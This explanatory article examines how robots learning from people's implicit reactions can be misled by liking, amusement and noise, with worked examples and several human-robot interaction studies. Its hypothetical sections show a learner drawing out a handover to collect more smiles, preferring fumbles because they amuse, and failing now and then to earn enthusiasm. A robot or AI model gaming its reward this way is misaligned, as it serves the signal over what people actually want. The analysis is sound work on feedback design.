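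*Signal or 'Noise'* shows how noisy human reactions to a robot can be in public. People smiled at its coffee-making robot, but also at their companions, passers-by and phones. Their first visible reaction to an error came an average of 18.8 seconds after they could have noticed it, though the delay varied greatly. By then the robot may have moved on, and a robot that learns from reactions could link a smile to the wrong action.

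This kind of noise tends to average out over many reactions if it is unrelated to what the robot does, but liking and amusement don't. They can mislead a learner in different ways. The model is simplified, since people may laugh more readily at a robot they already like, but it is enough to show both problems.

### When liking stays the same

Suppose a person likes the robot equally at all times, and this adds 1 point to every reaction. A clean grasp and a fumble both gain the same point, so the better act still scores higher. Whole episodes also keep their ranking if they all have the same length. For example, if every episode lasts ten steps, each gains 10 points.

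The order can change if the robot controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose it adds up the reactions from every step, and it can hand over a cup in 4 steps or draw it out to 10. The person prefers the quick handover.

| | Quick handover | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 10 |
| Total approval | 4 | 1 |
| Total liking, at 1 point per step | 4 | 10 |
| Score | 8 | 11 |

The slow handover scores higher because it gives the person more time to smile at the robot. It loses 3 points of approval but adds 6 steps, so its total is higher whenever liking is worth more than half a point per step.

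Being disliked can make a robot give up early. If the robot loses 2 points at every step because the person strongly dislikes it, the quick handover scores 4 − 8 = −4, while giving up after one step with no approval scores −2.

Averaging the reactions over the steps solves the problem in this example. At 1 point of liking per step, the quick handover averages 2.0 points and the slow one 1.1. Cui and colleagues' taxi avoided the problem differently. It used faces to estimate each object's value instead of collecting points for every second of smiling.

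### When the fumble is the charming part

A more serious problem arises when the error itself causes the amusement or the liking. In the next example, a person approves of a clean grasp and disapproves of a fumble, but finds the fumble very funny. The example uses invented numbers and omits noise because it averages to zero.

| | Clean grasp | Fumble |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the act | +1.0 | −1.0 |
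| Liking for the robot | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Amusement | 0 | +2.5 |
| Reaction | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A robot that learns only from the bottom row will infer that the person wants fumbles. The two acts differ by 2 points in approval, so the ranking reverses whenever the fumble adds more than 2 points of amusement. Extra liking caused by the fumble would have the same effect.

Collecting more reactions doesn't help. A third of the people who met the faulty robot in Salzburg wanted its faults fixed, but a robot that used likeability ratings as its reward would probably still choose the faulty script over the flawless one. If the faulty script's true lead is the 0.37 points observed there and the ratings follow a bell curve, the robot would choose it about two-thirds of the time after trying each script on one person, and about 97% of the time after trying each on 20 people.

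Amusement may wear off. If it halves each time the same person sees a fumble, the second fumble draws a reaction of only 0.75. The average over both fumbles is then about 1.4, just below the score for a clean grasp, and the learner goes back to grasping properly. A robot that lives with one family might correct itself this way after a few fumbles, but a robot in a hotel lobby meets new guests every day, so its fumbles may stay amusing.

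Surprise can also inflate the reward for success. One customer gave a coffee robot a thumbs up for an ordinary step after it had failed earlier. Few people would do that for a robot that had worked all along, so a robot that learns from reactions might get more enthusiasm by failing now and then than by working every time.

### Whether a smile is evidence of an error

A robot could also treat a smile as a sign that something has gone wrong. Mirnig and colleagues concluded that gaze shifts and laughter are the most promising signals for detecting errors because they were the most frequent reactions to errors in Salzburg. But a robot would also need to know how often people react in these ways when there has been no error.

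Bayes' rule gives the other half. It says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability:

P(error | smile) = P(smile | error) × P(error) / P(smile)

P(error | smile) is the chance that the robot made an error, given that the person smiled. P(smile) is how often people smile overall, which depends on how often they smile after correct acts.

In Salzburg, people smiled or laughed 59 times across 152 error situations, or 0.39 times per situation. Some people may have smiled more than once at the same error, so at most 39% of errors drew a smile. If a robot gets one act in five wrong and people smile at 39% of its errors, 100 acts will include 20 errors, which draw about 8 smiles. If people also smile after 10% of correct acts, the other 80 acts draw 8 smiles as well, so about half of the smiles follow an error.

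The result changes a great deal with the rate of smiling after correct acts:

| Correct acts that draw a smile | Chance of an error before a smile | Chance of an error after a smile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 39% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 14% |

A smile is evidence of an error only if people smile more often after errors than after correct acts. If they smile equally often after both, the robot can't learn from a smile whether it made an error. If they smile more often after correct acts, a smile is evidence of success. The Salzburg counts cover only the faulty robot, so they can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

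### Teaching a robot the Hokey Pokey

Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, counted reactions to both correct and incorrect behaviour. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance in which dancers put one limb in, take it out and shake it. The participants thought the study was about how well people can teach robots.

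The robot watched each movement and then performed what it had learned. The researchers programmed it to make one obvious mistake, either adding three movements to a limb's sequence or leaving out most of the sequence. It also made unplanned mistakes when it misread what a person was doing. After each performance, it asked whether it had done the dance correctly.

Two coders counted how often participants reacted while the robot danced. The table gives the average number of reactions during each stretch of moves for one limb.

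| Reaction | Robot correct | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In the averages Hayes and colleagues report, people smiled and nodded about twice as often when the robot made mistakes as when it danced correctly. These averages don't support the researchers' statement that smiles and nods commonly went with correct dancing, but they do support their statement that frowns and head shakes went with mistakes.

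One explanation is that the mistakes amused people. The researchers noticed that some participants seemed to find a mistake funny the first time but reacted negatively when it happened again, as in the example of the fading joke. Another is that people reacted more when the robot was wrong because they were watching more closely or because three extra movements made the sequence longer.

If these averages were probabilities, and one performance in five was wrong, the chance that a performance was wrong would rise from 20% to about 35% after a smile, about 39% after a frown and 84% after a head shake. A head shake would therefore be far more useful than a smile to a robot trying to detect its mistakes, although people shook their heads at only about one mistake in five.

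The sample is too small for these figures to be reliable. One participant produced about 78 reactions and three produced fewer than 12 each, so a single expressive person could have shifted the averages. The large differences between people are also a problem for a robot that learns from reactions, because a blank face may mean disapproval in one person and nothing in another.

One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again while the robot danced. When the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, the participant said yes. A robot that learned from the participant's face would have concluded that it had danced incorrectly.

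### How a robot's record affects what people teach it

Some of the dance teachers paid less attention after the robot made a mistake. One looked away the whole time the robot was moving one limb correctly. A robot that fails early may therefore get less feedback later, when it is doing well and could learn what to keep doing.

A larger experiment found that people correct the same error differently depending on how competent they think the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the correct hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. Without help, the competent version would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the incompetent version in 25%.

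People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < .0001) and were more likely to correct the competent robot unnecessarily (p = .0171). The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors, and would correct the incompetent one even when it was about to succeed.

Some learning methods treat the lack of a correction as approval. With the incompetent robot, such a method would count many errors as approved. People may have got tired of correcting this robot, since it needed 48 corrections and the competent one needed 16. They may also have stopped believing that it could learn. Wang and colleagues' results show that people's feedback on one act can depend on what the robot did before, even when they know that the feedback is for teaching. The study varied the robot's ability and not how likeable it was,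 so it doesn't show that liking has the same effect.

Teachers don't seem to become more forgiving just because a robot is improving. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, first asked 173 people how serious various errors in preparing food would be. Another 138 people then taught a robot online how they liked food prepared. The robot improved over several practice rounds, then made a small error, a big error or no error at the end.

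Aliasghari (2021) found in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* that small errors by a robot significantly reduced its teachers' trust, and big errors reduced it further. This happened even though the teachers' opinion of the robot had improved during practice. The researchers had expected teachers to overlook a small mistake by a robot that was clearly making progress.

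These results concern trust, and the teachers may have liked the robot as much as before. If so, a robot that learned from smiles could keep making small errors without any sign that its teacher was losing confidence in it.

### Asking about the act

The most direct way to find out whether people approve of an act is to ask them. The dancing robot asked whether it had danced correctly, and people whose faces showed little gave it a clear answer. Asking "Should I do it the same way next time?" would be even better, because a person can laugh at a fumble and still not want the robot to repeat it.

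Kate Candon, a robotics researcher at Yale, has tried to teach robots from implicit feedback. She says in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) that using it alone was "just so hard". She now combines it with explicit feedback from buttons for "good job" and "bad job".

Asking too often would cancel the main advantage of implicit feedback. One of the dance teachers complained of losing focus while the robot repeated parts it had already got right. People also can't report an error they haven't noticed, and some may answer kindly to spare the robot's feelings. The results from Wang and colleagues are further evidence that explicit feedback is not a pure measure of approval either.

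### Comparing two acts by the same robot

A robot can also compare a person's reactions to two of its own acts by subtracting one from the other. If the person likes the robot equally during both, the liking cancels out. In the earlier example, the clean grasp scores 1.5 and the fumble 2.0 with liking included, or 1.0 and 1.5 without it, so the difference is half a point in both cases.

The fumble still scores higher because subtracting liking leaves the amusement. The robot would have to ask which of the two acts to repeat.

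The order of the acts can also bias the comparison. If a fumble makes the person fonder of the robot, a clean grasp will get a warmer reaction after the fumble than before it. Trying the acts in both orders would reduce this problem, though affection may build up over a session in either order.

### Treating liking as a separate unknown

A more sophisticated robot could estimate liking and approval separately. Liking probably changes slowly, while approval can change from one act to the next. If a person smiles at everything the robot does, it can attribute most of the smiling to liking and look for signs of approval in the rest.

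A robot can't distinguish approval from amusement by smiles alone. A reaction of 2.0 could come from a person who approves of the act by 1.5 points and likes the robot by 0.5, or from the person who laughed at the fumble. If fumbles are always funny, the robot couldn't work out which explanation is right even after a thousand more smiles.

Occasional questions could help the robot learn whether a smile means approval of what it did. Suppose it asks about one fumble in ten, and people nearly always say it shouldn't do that again. It can then learn that smiles after fumbles go with disapproval, and discount the smiles after the nine fumbles it didn't ask about. To do this, it has to consider what it had just done, which the taxi network did not do.

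Candon's dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, proposes a model that learns people's preferences from explicit and implicit feedback together. Interpreting this feedback also requires context. In the interview, she describes a player who looked confused about something that had happened to the player herself, so the researchers wanted to filter out that reaction before drawing conclusions.

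### Learning what is normal for each person

Some people's faces hardly move and others react to everything, so a robot could learn each person's usual level of expression and subtract it. The 2025 study went further by training a separate brain-signal decoder for each of its 12 participants to learn what that person's signals looked like. Cui and colleagues expect a network trained on a particular person to work better than a general one.

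Subtracting a baseline also removes constant liking. In the cup example, it takes 1 point off every step, which leaves 4 points for the quick handover and 1 for the slow one. It doesn't remove amusement, because the person's reaction to a funny fumble still differs from their usual expression.

The baseline can also change during a session. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed 72 people as they played six games of Space Invaders with a NAO robot. In some games, the robot's spaceship crossed to the person's side of the screen to help. People's faces moved significantly less during these visits in the last two games than in the middle two.

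The robot also helped differently in the last two games, which could explain part of the drop. But people were already less expressive on its third visit in the fourth game than on its first visit in the third game, although its strategy was the same both times. In a second experiment, 40 people posing for a robot photographer became slightly less expressive over the whole session, although they became more expressive as each photograph approached.

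A robot that learned a person's baseline in the first few minutes could later mistake a calmer face for disapproval and abandon behaviour the person still wanted. Updating the baseline continuously would help, but if the robot's work was getting steadily worse, the robot might treat the person's growing displeasure as the new baseline.

The Space Invaders players also rated the robot by pressing keys while the camera recorded their faces. Candon and colleagues have published both sets of data, so other researchers could count how often people smiled while giving the robot a bad rating.
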